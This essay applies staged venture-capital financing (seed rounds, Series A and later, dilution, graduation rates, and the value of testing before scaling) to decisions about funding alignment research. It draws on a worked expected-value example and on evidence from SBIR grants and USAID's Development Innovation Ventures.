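# Staged Venture Financing as a Model for Scaling Up Alignment Research Funding

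## How does venture capital finance a company in stages?

In staged venture financing, investors fund a young company in successive rounds, deciding on each round after they have seen what the company did with the money from the last one. Venture capitalists buy shares in private companies that are too new and too uncertain for a bank to lend to. The first sums are small. If the early results are good, the same investors or larger ones put in several times as much. If the results are bad, the investors keep the money they have not yet paid out. *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) traces the modern industry to the American Research & Development Corporation, which the Harvard professor Georges Doriot formed with Boston civic leaders in 1946. Staged investment was already among Doriot's principles.

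Funders of AI alignment research face a similar decision. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people mean them to do, including when the systems become more capable than people. AI companies fund much of it themselves, and the rest of the money comes mainly from philanthropists and governments. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies largely on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, while the Long-Term Future Fund pools smaller donations. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. None of these grants buys a share in anything, so a funder who gives $200,000 to a research agenda (a programme of work built on one idea) and likes the results must decide whether to give $2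 million or $20 million next without a share price to consult.

### One company from seed to exit

Suppose two founders start Harrow, an invented company whose software schedules operating theatres for hospitals. They divide 10 million shares between them (real founders would also set some aside for employees). Once they have a prototype that works in one hospital, they raise a seed round, the first substantial money from professional investors. A venture firm pays $4 million for 2 million new shares, at $2 each. Harrow now has 12 million shares, and the firm owns a sixth of them. Harrow's valuation is the price of the newest share multiplied by the number of shares, which is $24 million. This does not mean that anyone would buy the whole company for that amount.

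Two years later twenty hospitals are paying for the software, and the founders raise a Series A, the usual name for the round after seed (later rounds take the letters B, C and so on). One firm acts as lead investor. It negotiates the price and terms with the founders and usually takes the largest part of the round, and other investors may join at the same price. The new investors buy 3 million shares at $5 each, for a total of $15 million. The seed investor still has 2 million shares, but there are now 15 million in total, so its share of the company has fallen from 16.7% to 13.3%, which investors call dilution. At the new price, though, its shares are worth $10 million instead of $4 million. This increase is called a mark-up. The seed investor raises the estimated value of its stake to match the price the new investors paid, but it has not received any cash. To keep its 16.7% share, it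 would have had to buy 500,000 of the new shares for $2.5 million, and early investors often negotiate the right to do so.

Harrow then goes through two growth rounds and a sale:

| Event | What Harrow has shown | Money raised | Price per share | Valuation | Seed investor's share | Value of the seed stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A working prototype | $4m | $2 | $24m | 16.7% | $4m |
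| Series A | Paying users | $15m | $5 | $75m | 13.3% | $10m |
| Series B | Revenue tripling in a year | $24m | $12 | $204m | 11.8% | $24m |
| Series C | Growth in new countries | $40m | $20 | $380m | 10.5% | $40m |
| Sale | A buyer for the whole company | none | $30 | $570m | 10.5% | $60m |

The sale is the exit, when investors receive cash and outside buyers set the company's value. The other common exit is a stock-market listing. The seed investor gets back fifteen times its money, the Series A investors six times, and the Series C investors one and a half times. Harrow has raised $83 million in total. If no hospital had wanted the software after the seed round, investors would have lost $4 million of that, and the other $79 million would have gone elsewhere.

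Harrow is close to the middle of the market, except that it ended well. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, gives medians from more than 1,000 rounds that software companies raised in the six months to July 2026, using data from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to record who owns their shares. The median seed round was $4.1 million at a valuation of $24.3 million, the median Series A was $14.4 million at $80 million, and the median Series B was $25 million at $191 million. The share of the company that founders give up falls as the rounds get larger, from 18% at seed to 12% at Series B and 8% at Series D.

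Investors look for different evidence at each round. At seed, they can judge little beyond the founders, their target market and perhaps a prototype. By Series A they want users and revenue, and by Series B they want to see revenue growing fast. Custom and competition set the standard for each round, and it changes over time. Walker reports that one investor turned down a company with $1.5 million of annual recurring revenue and $5 million projected for the following year, because the investor thought this was no longer enough for a Series A. Walker thought the decision made sense for someone who had met several similar companies that year, but added that the best start-ups can look worse at a first meeting than ones that later fail.

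*Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2002) examines the internal memoranda that 11 venture firms wrote on 67 investments, most of them from the late 1990s. Investors cited a large or growing market as an attraction in 46 of the 67. They cited the quality of the managers as a reason to invest in about 60% of the memoranda, and doubts about the managers as a risk in about as many. They cited good performance to date in only 27%. Even in these commercial investments, where 42 of the 67 companies already had revenue, much of the case for investing rested on judgments about people and prospects. Median annual sales just before the investment were $1.6 million, and the median forecast in the memoranda for four years later was more than $80 million.

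A venture fund usually has a life of ten years, after which it must return money to the pension funds and universities that supplied it, as Lerner and Nanda explain. Venture capitalists therefore prefer companies whose main uncertainties can be resolved in a few years for a modest sum. Software suits them well because a small team can build a product and find out within months whether anyone wants it. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe how venture capitalists also invested in renewable energy companies working on solar and biofuels, but largely withdrew after learning that such technologies need large plants before anyone can tell whether they work.

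### What a round is for

A financing round tests the idea, disciplines the founders, and sets a price that outsiders can see. Venture capitalists rarely need to distinguish these functions, but someone who uses staged financing for another purpose might get one without the others.

The case for treating each round as a test is that investors are bad at predicting which companies will succeed. In 1999 Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, two venture firms, each put $12.5 million into Google, when Yahoo and AltaVista dominated search. By 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times its cost. Other investors had passed, including a partner at Bessemer Ventures who avoided even meeting the founders. One famous success proves little, but Kerr and colleagues also studied every American start-up in a commercial database that received its first early-stage venture round between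 1985 and 2009. About 55% of them lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of all gross returns. Kerr and colleagues had to guess the value of many unreported exits, but they found that the pattern held over a wide range of guesses.

They also had access to the records of one large and successful venture firm, which had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each company at the time of the first investment. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return multiple was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns. Companies that did extremely well had received scores that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the failures. In a separate sample of angel investors (individuals who invest their own money at an early stage), the correlation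 between initial interest and eventual success was even lower.

Venture capitalists may still have good judgment, because the scores cover only companies in which the firm had decided to invest. Venture firms have historically backed about 1% of the business plans they receive, according to Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited*. The differences among the companies they select are small and hard to see, so any score will predict less well for those companies than for all applicants. But a funder who has already chosen a few promising candidates faces the same difficulty, and the experts' first impressions were nearly useless for telling which of the chosen companies deserved the most money. Kerr and colleagues therefore describe a venture firm as holding a portfolio of tests, most of which come out negative. The firm makes its money by investing more, at a good price,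 in the few that come out positive.

Staging also disciplines how founders spend money. Founders know more than their investors about how the work is going, and they do not bear the full cost of wasting funds. Gompers and Lerner give the textbook example of a manager who rents lavish offices because he gets all the enjoyment while paying only part of the cost. If investors hold back most of the money, founders must return every year or two and explain their progress and spending. Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses that arise when one person spends another's money, and they expect investors to use shorter stages where those costs are higher.

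Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to test whether investors monitor more often when agency costs are likely to be higher. Gompers expected these costs to rise when a company owns few physical assets, when most of its value lies in future growth, and when its assets are of little use to anyone else, and used features of each company's industry to stand for these conditions. Investors monitored more often, and so financed in shorter steps, in industries with a lower ratio of tangible assets to total assets, higher spending on research and development, or higher market-to-book ratios. A higher market-to-book ratio means that the stock market values companies further above the accounting value of their assets, usually because buyers expect growth. The investors gathered information at intervals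 and kept the option of ending support for companies that had little chance of going public.

An alignment research group would be at the extreme of all these scales, since it has almost no tangible assets and spends money only on research. By the study's logic, it should receive its money in short stages. The study's result could have two explanations: in research-heavy industries, founders can mislead investors most easily, and everyone, including the founders, has the most to learn from the next year's work. Short stages would make sense under either explanation.

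Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, offers evidence that separates the two explanations a little better. Venture capitalists located farther from a company financed it in more rounds, with less time between rounds and less money in each. Distance makes it harder to check on the founders but has no obvious bearing on how uncertain their idea is, so the pattern points towards monitoring. The memoranda that Kaplan and Strömberg read also point that way. In the median round of their sample, investors committed $6 million but paid only $4.8 million at the start. The rest depended on milestones, which are results specified in the contract in advance. Companies without revenue faced more of these conditions, as did companies with what Kaplan and Strömberg call internal risks, matters on which the founders were likely to know more than the investor.

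This discipline has weakened. Lerner and Nanda describe how competition among investors in the 2010s led to terms that favoured founders, and how the falling cost of starting a software company encouraged "spray and pray", in which a firm tests many start-ups with small seed investments and supervises them very little until it sees which are promising. Lerner and Nanda think this has drawbacks, citing the later troubles of Uber, Theranos and WeWork, whose founders raised enormous sums with little formal oversight. Those three companies were far past the seed stage when the trouble came, so their cases are more relevant to scaling up without supervision than to seeding without it.

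The price is the part of a funding round that people outside the company can use. When a lead investor pays $5 for a share of Harrow, an engineer with a job offer from the company, rival investors, and the pension fund whose money sits in the seed investor's fund all learn something about Harrow's value without having to examine its software. The price is credible because the lead investor did examine the software and then put money into the company. Investors look for the same reassurance from one another. Gompers and Lerner note that a venture firm often invests only if another firm agrees that the company is attractive and joins the investment.

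Prices can still mislead everybody at once. In the early 1980s, venture capitalists financed 19 disk-drive makers, making two-thirds of the investments in 1982 and 1983, while the stock market valued computer hardware companies highly. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value. More recently, Walker's figures show that the valuation needed to rank in the top 5% of seed rounds rose from $72.2 million to $200.4 million in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That rise owes more to demand for AI companies than to better founders. Prices can also fall between rounds. When new investors pay less per share than the previous ones did, the round is called a down round. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that 11.4% of rounds were down rounds in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a peak of 22% in 2023.

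Until an exit, a mark-up is an informed opinion. Gompers and Lerner wrote in 2003 that venture firms tended to be extremely conservative in reporting the value of their holdings until a company was listed or sold. An exit can take a long time. Kaplan and Strömberg studied 67 companies, most of which had received their first venture money between 1996 and 1999. By the time of the study, 17 had gone public, ten had been sold, three had been liquidated, and 37 were still private. Some investors now get cash earlier through tender offers, in which a private company arranges for its shareholders to sell some of their shares. Shad (2026), in *Carta Data Minute*, counts 71 tender offers on Carta's system in the first half of 2026, worth about $3 billion.

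### How many companies reach the next round

A company that has spent its seed money needs an investor to lead its next round, and most companies now don't find one quickly. The old rule of thumb was that about half of seed-funded companies would eventually raise a Series A. Walker (2025), in *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A*, checked this against data on 13,466 American start-ups. Around six in ten of those that raised seed money between 2016 and 2018 went on to raise a Series A, though these were early Carta customers and may not have been typical. The figure was 51% for companies that raised seed money in 2020. For those that raised it in 2022, the figure was 24% as of November 2025, about three to four years after their seed rounds.

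Younger companies have had less time to raise a Series A, so comparing groups over the same period is fairer. Walker (2026), in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, uses a set of 12,249 rounds and reports that 32.6% of companies that raised seed rounds in the last quarter of 2019 had a Series A within two years. No quarterly group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* gives a two-year rate of roughly 14% to 17%, and a median gap between seed and Series A of about 1.9 years for the second half of 2025. There are signs of a recovery. Carta's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* reports that 12.9% of companies that raised seed money in the third quarter of 2024 had a Series A within a year, the highest one-year rate in three years.

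Some companies that never raise again earn enough revenue to need no more investors, although Walker doubts that there are many of these, and others are acquired. The rates therefore overstate failure somewhat. They also depend on the supply of money as well as the quality of the companies. According to Walker (2026), in *Series A to Series B Is the Hardest Startup Leap*, 40% of companies that raised a Series A in 2020 had a Series B within two years, compared with only 15% of those that raised one in 2022. The second group is unlikely to have been less than half as good, but it sought its next round after a funding boom had ended, while the first group had done so during the boom. Lerner and Nanda make a related point about small early-stage funds, which cannot finance a company all the way to an exit by themselves and so depend on larger investors to take over. A sound company can fail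 because those investors have lost interest in its field, and early investors who foresee this will choose companies that the larger firms are likely to want.

A company's odds of raising the next round don't improve much as it advances. *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates* (Walker, 2026) found that almost the same proportion of companies reached the next round within two years from seed, from Series A and from Series B. The standard rises with the sum invested, so later rounds don't get much easier even though earlier ones weeded out weaker companies. A seed investor asks whether the product works at all, while a Series C investor paying $20 a share for Harrow needs reasons to think the company will be worth much more than $380 million, and a company that passed every earlier test may still be unable to give any.

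## When does paying in stages beat paying at once?

A seed grant is a small first grant to find out whether a research agenda deserves more funding. Most of its value comes from informing the larger decision that follows. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gave an early mathematical treatment of this point. A funder deciding whether to pay for a project's next step should take into account that they can review the project again later, with newer information. A first grant can therefore be worth making even if the funder expects to stop after it.

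### A worked example

Suppose an agenda would cost $50 million to pursue at full scale. The funder thinks that it has a 5% chance of working and that success would be worth $600 million. A $1 million seed grant would pay for a test. An agenda that would succeed at full scale has an 80% chance of passing, and one that would fail has a 10% chance.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
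| p | Chance, before the test, that the agenda is good | 5% |
| V | Value of success | $600m |
| C | Cost of the scale-up | $50m |
| c | Cost of the seed grant | $1m |
| s | Chance that a good agenda passes the test | 80% |
| f | Chance that a bad agenda passes the test | 10% |

Paying at once is worth pV − C. Here pV is 5 per cent of $600 million, or $30 million, and C is $50 million, so the funder would lose $20 million on average.

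Now imagine 1,000 agendas like this one, of which 50 are good and 950 bad. If the funder tests them all, 40 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones pass. The funder scales up 135 agendas instead of 1,000 and still gets 40 of the 50 possible successes. For a single agenda, paying in stages is worth

psV − C(ps + (1 − p)f) − c.

The first term, $24 million, is the expected value of the successes that pass the test. The second, $6.75 million, is the cost of the scale-up multiplied by the 13.5% chance of having to pay it. Subtracting the second term and the $1 million seed grant from the first leaves the funder with an average gain of $16.25 million.

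A scale-up breaks even when the chance of success is C/V, or 8.3%. The agenda starts below that threshold. A pass raises its chance to about 30% (40 out of 135), and a fail lowers it to about 1% (10 out of 865). Most scale-ups will therefore be false positives, meaning agendas that passed but do not work at full scale. The policy is still a good one because a 30% chance is well above break-even.

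Without the test, the funder's best choice would be to give nothing. If the test were free, the funder would gain $17.25 million, so that is the most the funder should pay for it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, give a commercial example with the same structure. A company needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so investing at once loses $1 million on average. An experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the company's chance of success to 10%. A bad result would mean the company cannot succeed. After a good result, investing would gain $89 million on average. An investor should therefore pay up to $8.9 million for the experiment, even though investing without it would lose money on average.

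The $1 billion in that example is a price that buyers might one day pay, but the $600 million in the alignment example is the most the funder would pay for a successful result, and no market will ever correct that valuation. The choice between staging and paying at once can depend on this figure alone. If the funder values success at $200 million, staging gains only $0.25 million. If the funder values it at $6 billion, paying at once is worth $250 million and staging about $232 million. Even a failed test would leave a 1.2% chance of $6 billion, which is worth more than the scale-up costs, so the funder has no reason to wait for the test.

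Testing can be worthwhile even for a funder who thinks a solution to alignment would be worth trillions, because the budget is limited and money spent on one agenda is not available for others. If the funder's other grants produce $5 of value for every $1 spent, the scale-up costs $250 million in lost opportunities and the seed grant costs $5 million. At a valuation of $6 billion, staging is worth about $201 million, compared with $50 million for paying at once.

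### Five conditions

Staging works well if the test is cheap, the test is informative, the scale-up costs much more than the test, the delay is tolerable, and money for the scale-up will be available when the results come in. The table varies the example to show how much the first four conditions matter. All figures are average gains or losses in millions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Paying at once | Paying in stages |
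|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 16.25 |
| The seed grant costs $10m | −20 | 7.25 |
| Bad agendas pass 30% of the time | −20 | 6.75 |
| Bad agendas pass 50% of the time | −20 | −2.75 |
| The scale-up costs $5m | 25 | 22.3 |
| The starting chance of success is 20% | 70 | 83 |
| The starting chance is 20%, and success loses a fifth of its value during the test | 70 | 63.8 |
| The starting chance is 30% | 130 | 127.5 |

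A cheaper test lets a funder try ideas that are less likely to succeed. A $10 million seed grant pays for itself only if the agenda has at least a 3.4% chance of success, while for a $1 million grant, a 1.3% chance is enough.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measure how informative an experiment is by the gap between the project's value after a good result and its value after a bad one. In the example, the prospect of success is worth $178 million after a pass and $7 million after a fail. The gap narrows as more bad agendas pass. Once bad agendas pass more than about 44% of the time, staging loses money, because a pass then raises the chance of success only to about 9%, barely enough to justify the scale-up. Since 95% of the agendas are bad, a lenient test lets many of them through. A funder looking for rare successes should therefore worry more about false positives than about wrongly rejecting a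 few good agendas, though a test with few false positives is hard to design for alignment research.

Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. With a starting chance of 30%, a failed test still leaves the agenda with an 8.7% chance, slightly above the break-even point. The funder should scale it up anyway, so the $1 million spent on the test is wasted. A funder who rejects the agenda after a failed test loses another $1.5 million on average, because some agendas that fail are good. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove that, in general, an experiment is a waste of money if the project would still be worth funding after a bad outcome. With the example's other numbers unchanged, staging is the best choice for agendas with a starting chance between about 1.3% and 28%. The funder should give nothing below that range and pay at once above it.

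The funder must also be willing to stop. A funder who scales up regardless of the result loses $21 million on average, which is worse than never running the test. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that investors often want a reputation for patience with founders, and that those who promise not to shut projects down early will tend to choose safer ones. The promise removes the main reason to try a long shot.

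Paying at once is the better choice when the scale-up costs little, which in the example means less than about $8 million. In nuclear energy, the scale-up costs far more than the first stage, since a test reactor can cost up to $4 billion. Supercomputers that could simulate the inside of a reactor made it much cheaper to learn which designs might be worth building. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe how this let investors such as Bill Gates, who backed the nuclear start-up TerraPower, pay for a first look at a new design without committing to build it.

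How much delay matters depends on what the funder would have done otherwise. If the test takes a year and success loses 10% of its value in that time, the gain from staging in the original example falls from $16.25 million to $13.85 million. The funder should still wait, because paying at once would lose money. If the starting chance of success is 20%, paying at once is already worthwhile, and staging loses its advantage if the value of success falls by more than about 13.5% during the test. Alignment research could lose value that quickly if developers were about to settle on a system design that they would be unlikely to change later. Urgency is therefore a good reason to skip the test only if the agenda already deserves the full sum.

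### What investors did when testing became cheaper

In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet. Until then, a new internet company had to buy enough hardware to serve the customers it hoped for before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) uses this change to study how investors respond when early tests become cheaper. It covers the first venture rounds of 8,961 companies between 2002 and 2010. Eight groups of companies, including software and online retail, could make good use of rented computing, while others, such as drug and semiconductor companies, could not. The paper compares how the two sets changed after 2006.

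First rounds in the industries that benefited shrank by 15% to 27% relative to those in other industries. The number of companies receiving a first round there rose from about 375 to more than 700 a year, while elsewhere it rose from 350 to 450. Investors chose younger founders with less experience of starting companies and were 14% to 21% less likely to take a board seat. They gave follow-on money to a smaller proportion of companies, and more of the companies failed. Both established investors and newcomers adopted this approach, known as "spray and pray".

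To test whether failures rose because investors were backing more long shots or simply worse companies, Ewens and colleagues looked at the companies that did raise a second round. The smaller a company's chance of passing its first test, the more a pass should raise its value. In their model, passing makes a company with a 20% chance five times as valuable and one with a 10% chance ten times as valuable. In the industries that benefited, the increase in value between rounds was 15% to 20% larger than it would otherwise have been, which fits long shots better than worse companies. The comparison assumes that nothing else happened to the same industries in 2006. Leaving out the financial crisis year of 2009, or companies connected with smartphone apps, made no material difference.

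Three years after their first round, companies in the two sets of industries had raised similar total amounts. Cheap computing had therefore changed the timing of companies' funding needs more than the amount. Companies could delay their large expenses until they had evidence of demand, as staging requires.

The change also affected which technologies received money. Investment in the other industries, including renewable energy and drugs, did not fall, but their share of the total did. Early experiments in those two fields cost more and reveal less. The same preference for quick, cheap tests had turned venture capitalists away from solar and biofuels, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors have this preference regardless of how much society needs the results. A staged funder of alignment research would also be tempted to favor an agenda that can produce a convincing experiment in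 three months over one that needs three years of theory, even if the theory would be worth more.

### Whether the later money will be there

Investors use the term "financing risk" for the danger that a sound company will find no money for its next round. In the original example, if there is only a 50% chance that anyone will have $50 million available after a pass, staging is worth about $7.6 million instead of $16.25 million. With a starting chance of 20%, staging beats paying at once only if the later money is at least 85% likely to be available.

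Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, explain how fear about the next round can prevent a project from getting its first one. In their model, a project needs a fixed sum in each period until it either fails or finds a buyer. Investors use a public signal, such as the mood of the market, to predict whether others will invest in the next period. There is always enough capital in total, and all the investors are rational. The best projects get money whatever the signal, and the worst never do. Projects in between get money only as long as investors expect one another to keep investing. When the signal turns bad, each investor stays out because the others are likely to, which makes the prediction come true.

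This happens only if the fear reduces what the project is worth today. In the model it does, because a company with no other source of money must accept a lower price from a buyer. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention that nervous employees looking for other jobs would have a similar effect. An alignment agenda has no buyer to bargain with, but it has employees, and a good researcher may not leave a secure job for a one-year project if nobody can say who would pay for the second year.

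Only an investor who could fund the company indefinitely can ignore what other investors might do. One with enough money for two rounds will judge the second round as the market does and refuse to pay for the same reasons. If the company needs $5 million a period and investors require a 10% return, funding it indefinitely takes $50 million. A large philanthropic funder may be able to do this for a small research group, but a fund that makes $200,000 grants cannot.

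A binding promise of future money works better, and it would remove financing risk entirely if the contract could specify every circumstance in which the investor may stop, but real contracts cannot. Payments tied to milestones help, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that they rarely cover more than one future round, and that clear milestones are hard to define for the most innovative projects. A firm promise therefore means that some money will keep going to an idea after it has failed. This is a small risk for a coal power plant, whose technology is well understood, so investors can commit the whole sum at the start. A new kind of biofuel refinery needs a pilot plant and then a demonstration plant, and either might show that the process does not work. Projects like this gain the most from staging, but they are also the hardest to protect from financing risk, because investors cannot afford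 to promise all the money in advance. The refinery therefore remains exposed to changes in the market.

Evidence from earlier booms is consistent with this. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied start-ups that received their first venture money between 1984 and 2004. Those funded in busy markets were more likely to fail, but the ones that went public had higher valuations and more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The same investors made bolder choices when money was plentiful. If alignment funders behave similarly, a credible sign that scale-up money exists would change which seed grants they make today, as well as what happens to successful ones later.

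### What up-front money buys

Paying in stages has other drawbacks besides delay. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models a founder who can raise more money at the start than the first stage requires. The extra money makes the whole project cheaper because employees accept lower pay in return for job security, suppliers are easier to deal with, and the founder spends less time looking for the next investor. All of these benefits apply to a research group, but the savings would have to be large for paying at once to beat staging in the example. With a starting chance of 20%, staging is ahead by $13 million, so paying at once would have to cut the cost of the $50 million programme by more than a quarter to catch up. With a starting chance of 5%, the cut would have to be almost three-quarters.

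In Roth's model, the disadvantage of paying up front is that the investor cannot get the money back, and the founder may waste what remains if the early signs are bad. The best arrangement depends on how informative those signs are. If they are uninformative, the founder should raise as much as possible at the start without being tempted to abandon the project and waste the money immediately. If they are very informative, most of the money should come later. Founders who are free to choose raise more at the start than is best for the project, because they benefit from whatever they waste.

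Roth also considers a founder who would always return unspent money when the signs are bad. The investor should then pay the entire sum at the start. The work still proceeds in steps, and the project can still end early, but the founder has certainty in the meantime. An alignment funder who trusts a research group to return what it does not need could therefore pay in full and keep most of the advantage of staging. Besides being honest about money, the group would have to be willing to recognise that its own idea had failed.

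A staged funder also needs to know what a disappointing result means. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) models a project that may or may not be sound. Each round of money gives a sound project some chance of success, so each round without a success makes everyone more pessimistic. But the founder can secretly keep the money or neglect the work. The investor then sees no success and thinks less of the idea, while the founder knows it hasn't been properly tried and remains as hopeful as before.

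Funding therefore stops too early. Suppose success is worth $600 million and each $3 million round gives a sound project a 10% chance of achieving it. The money is well spent as long as the project is at least 5% likely to be sound. But the investor must expect to get the $3 million back, and the founder must expect to earn at least $3 million from doing the work, or they would do better to keep the money. The expected return must therefore be at least $6 million a round, so funding stops when the chance that the project is sound falls below 10%. A project that starts with a 50% chance of being sound gets up to 21 rounds instead of 28. Monitoring helps, and a long-term contract can extend the funding because the investor can accept losses in later rounds in return for a larger share of any early success.

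Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, include research foundations deciding whether to renew a grant among the cases their analysis covers. They compare investors who can see what the founder does with investors who cannot, and find that funding stops too early in both cases. When an investor sees that the founder misused the money, the idea still looks as promising as before, so the founder can ask for more. The investor's only defence is to release money more and more slowly. An investor who cannot see what happened grows less confident in the idea after each round without success and eventually stops funding it, which limits how long the founder can drag the project out. Bergemann and Hege find that the project is therefore worth more overall when the investor cannot see what the founder does.

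Alignment researchers do not receive a share of V, and most probably care more about their agenda succeeding than about spending the grant on themselves, so the model's exact cut-offs do not apply to them. But a funder can still mistake a badly run test for a bad idea. If poor execution lowered a good agenda's chance of passing from 80% to 60%, the gain from staging in the original example would fall from $16.25 million to $10.75 million. Spending some money to check how the researchers did the work, as well as what they found, would pay for itself because the funder would reject fewer good agendas.

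## Has staging worked where there is no revenue to judge by?

Harrow's later investors could count the hospitals that paid for its software. Government agencies, drug companies and charities also increase their support in steps, but for work that has no customers yet and may never have any, so they judge it by prototypes, randomised trials or a programme manager's opinion. Their records contain good evidence that small first grants can start valuable work, but much less evidence that funders chose well when they later gave the same projects larger sums. An alignment funder faces that later decision after a seed grant.

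### Research grants to small companies

The American government has given research grants to small companies in two steps since 1982, when Congress authorised the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The programme paid out about $2.5 billion in 2017 across 11 federal agencies. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, describes how the steps work at the Department of Energy. A Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, pays for nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. A company that has made progress can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million, which pays for larger demonstrations over two years. The government takes no shares and no rights to the inventions.

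It is usually hard to tell whether such grants help companies or merely go to those that would have done well anyway. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) avoids this problem by using the department's confidential rankings of applicants. Officials ranked about ten companies in each competition without knowing how many would receive a grant, which a separate office decided. A company just above the cutoff should therefore differ very little from one just below it, except that it received the money.

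*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early draft of the study, reports that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The effect was strongest for the youngest companies and in new fields such as solar and wind.

The officials' rankings, however, did not predict which companies would succeed, much as the venture partners' scores barely predicted returns. Howell therefore concludes that investors did not treat the grant as evidence of a company's quality. More likely, the companies spent the money on prototypes that investors could examine before deciding whether to invest. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests. That November it raised $1.6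 million from venture investors, and its chief executive credited the test work.

The larger grants did much less. By Howell's 2019 estimates, a Phase 1 grant raised a company's patents by about 250% from an average of 12, counting each patent more heavily if later patents cited it. A Phase 2 grant raised them by about 100% from an average of 20. That is roughly 30 extra patents for $150,000 and 20 for $1 million, so the smaller grant produced about ten times as many per dollar. Phase 2 had no statistically significant effect on employment, pay or revenue. Too few companies applied in each Phase 2 competition for Howell to compare those on either side of the award cutoff, so the Phase 2 estimates come from an ordinary comparison of winners and losers. If the winners were better companies to begin with, the true effects of Phase 2 were even smaller than these estimates.

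The reason seems to be that many of the best companies never applied for Phase 2. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply, and that companies with venture capital were over-represented among them. The rules excluded companies that were more than half owned by investors or had changed their business strategy. A company that learned from its first grant that it should do something else therefore could not get a second one.

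Howell's 2014 draft recommends moving money from Phase 2 to more numerous Phase 1 grants. An alignment funder should be slow to copy this. The Energy Department could stop after Phase 1 because venture capitalists were waiting to finance the companies whose prototypes worked, but an alignment group with a good first result usually has no such investor. An alignment funder may still lose grantees in a similar way, because AI companies hire alignment researchers. If they hire the most successful ones after a seed grant, the applicants for the follow-on grant will be weaker than the original group.

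The measures also leave out benefits to anyone other than the recipient, and most of the value of alignment research would go to others. Howell found little sign that these grants spread knowledge to other companies, while Cohen et al. (2026) argue that Energy Department awards stimulate complementary innovation elsewhere. If Cohen et al. are right, Phase 2 may have been worth more than the companies' own accounts suggest.

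Howell and colleagues later used Air Force competitions to compare ways of setting the first test. In conventional competitions, the Air Force requested something narrow, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open award increased a company's chances of raising venture capital and of having the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either. Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted newer companies, but open awards also had larger effects than conventional ones among companies that had applied to both kinds of competition.

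### Grants that grow with the evidence

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) came closer to what an alignment funder would want to do. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) opened it in October 2010 to find cheap ways of improving poor people's lives, and called its method a "Staged Financing Model". Stage 1 paid for pilots, Stage 2 for rigorous tests and Stage 3 for large-scale expansion. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped found DIV, has studied its first 43 awards with three colleagues. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer 2023) reports the results by stage.

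| Stage | Limit for one award | Awards | Total paid | Awards that reached over a million people | People reached per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pilot | $100,000 | 24 | $2.4m | 17% | 8.3 |
| 2: test | $1m | 18 | $9.6m | 25% | 8.1 |
| 3: transition to scale | $15m | 1 | $7.4m | 100% | 0.3 |

Kremer and colleagues estimate that these awards produced at least $17 of social benefit for every dollar spent. They could not value every project, so they calculated a lower limit. Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine of the 41 innovations reached more than a million people, and that five of those nine had good data on their effects. Kremer and colleagues counted only the benefits of those five until 2019, which came to $281 million, and divided them by the entire portfolio's cost of $16 million,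 including administration.

One of the five was a scheme to supply cheap reading glasses. In a trial among tea pickers, glasses had raised productivity by 22%. Kremer and colleagues assumed half that gain for the 6.8 million pairs the scheme distributed, and credited DIV with 5% of the benefit because it had supplied 5% of the money spent on developing the innovation. Even on these assumptions, DIV's $430,000 returned $31.8 million. Another of the five put stickers in Kenyan minibuses urging passengers to complain about dangerous driving. The stickers reduced accidents by 25%.

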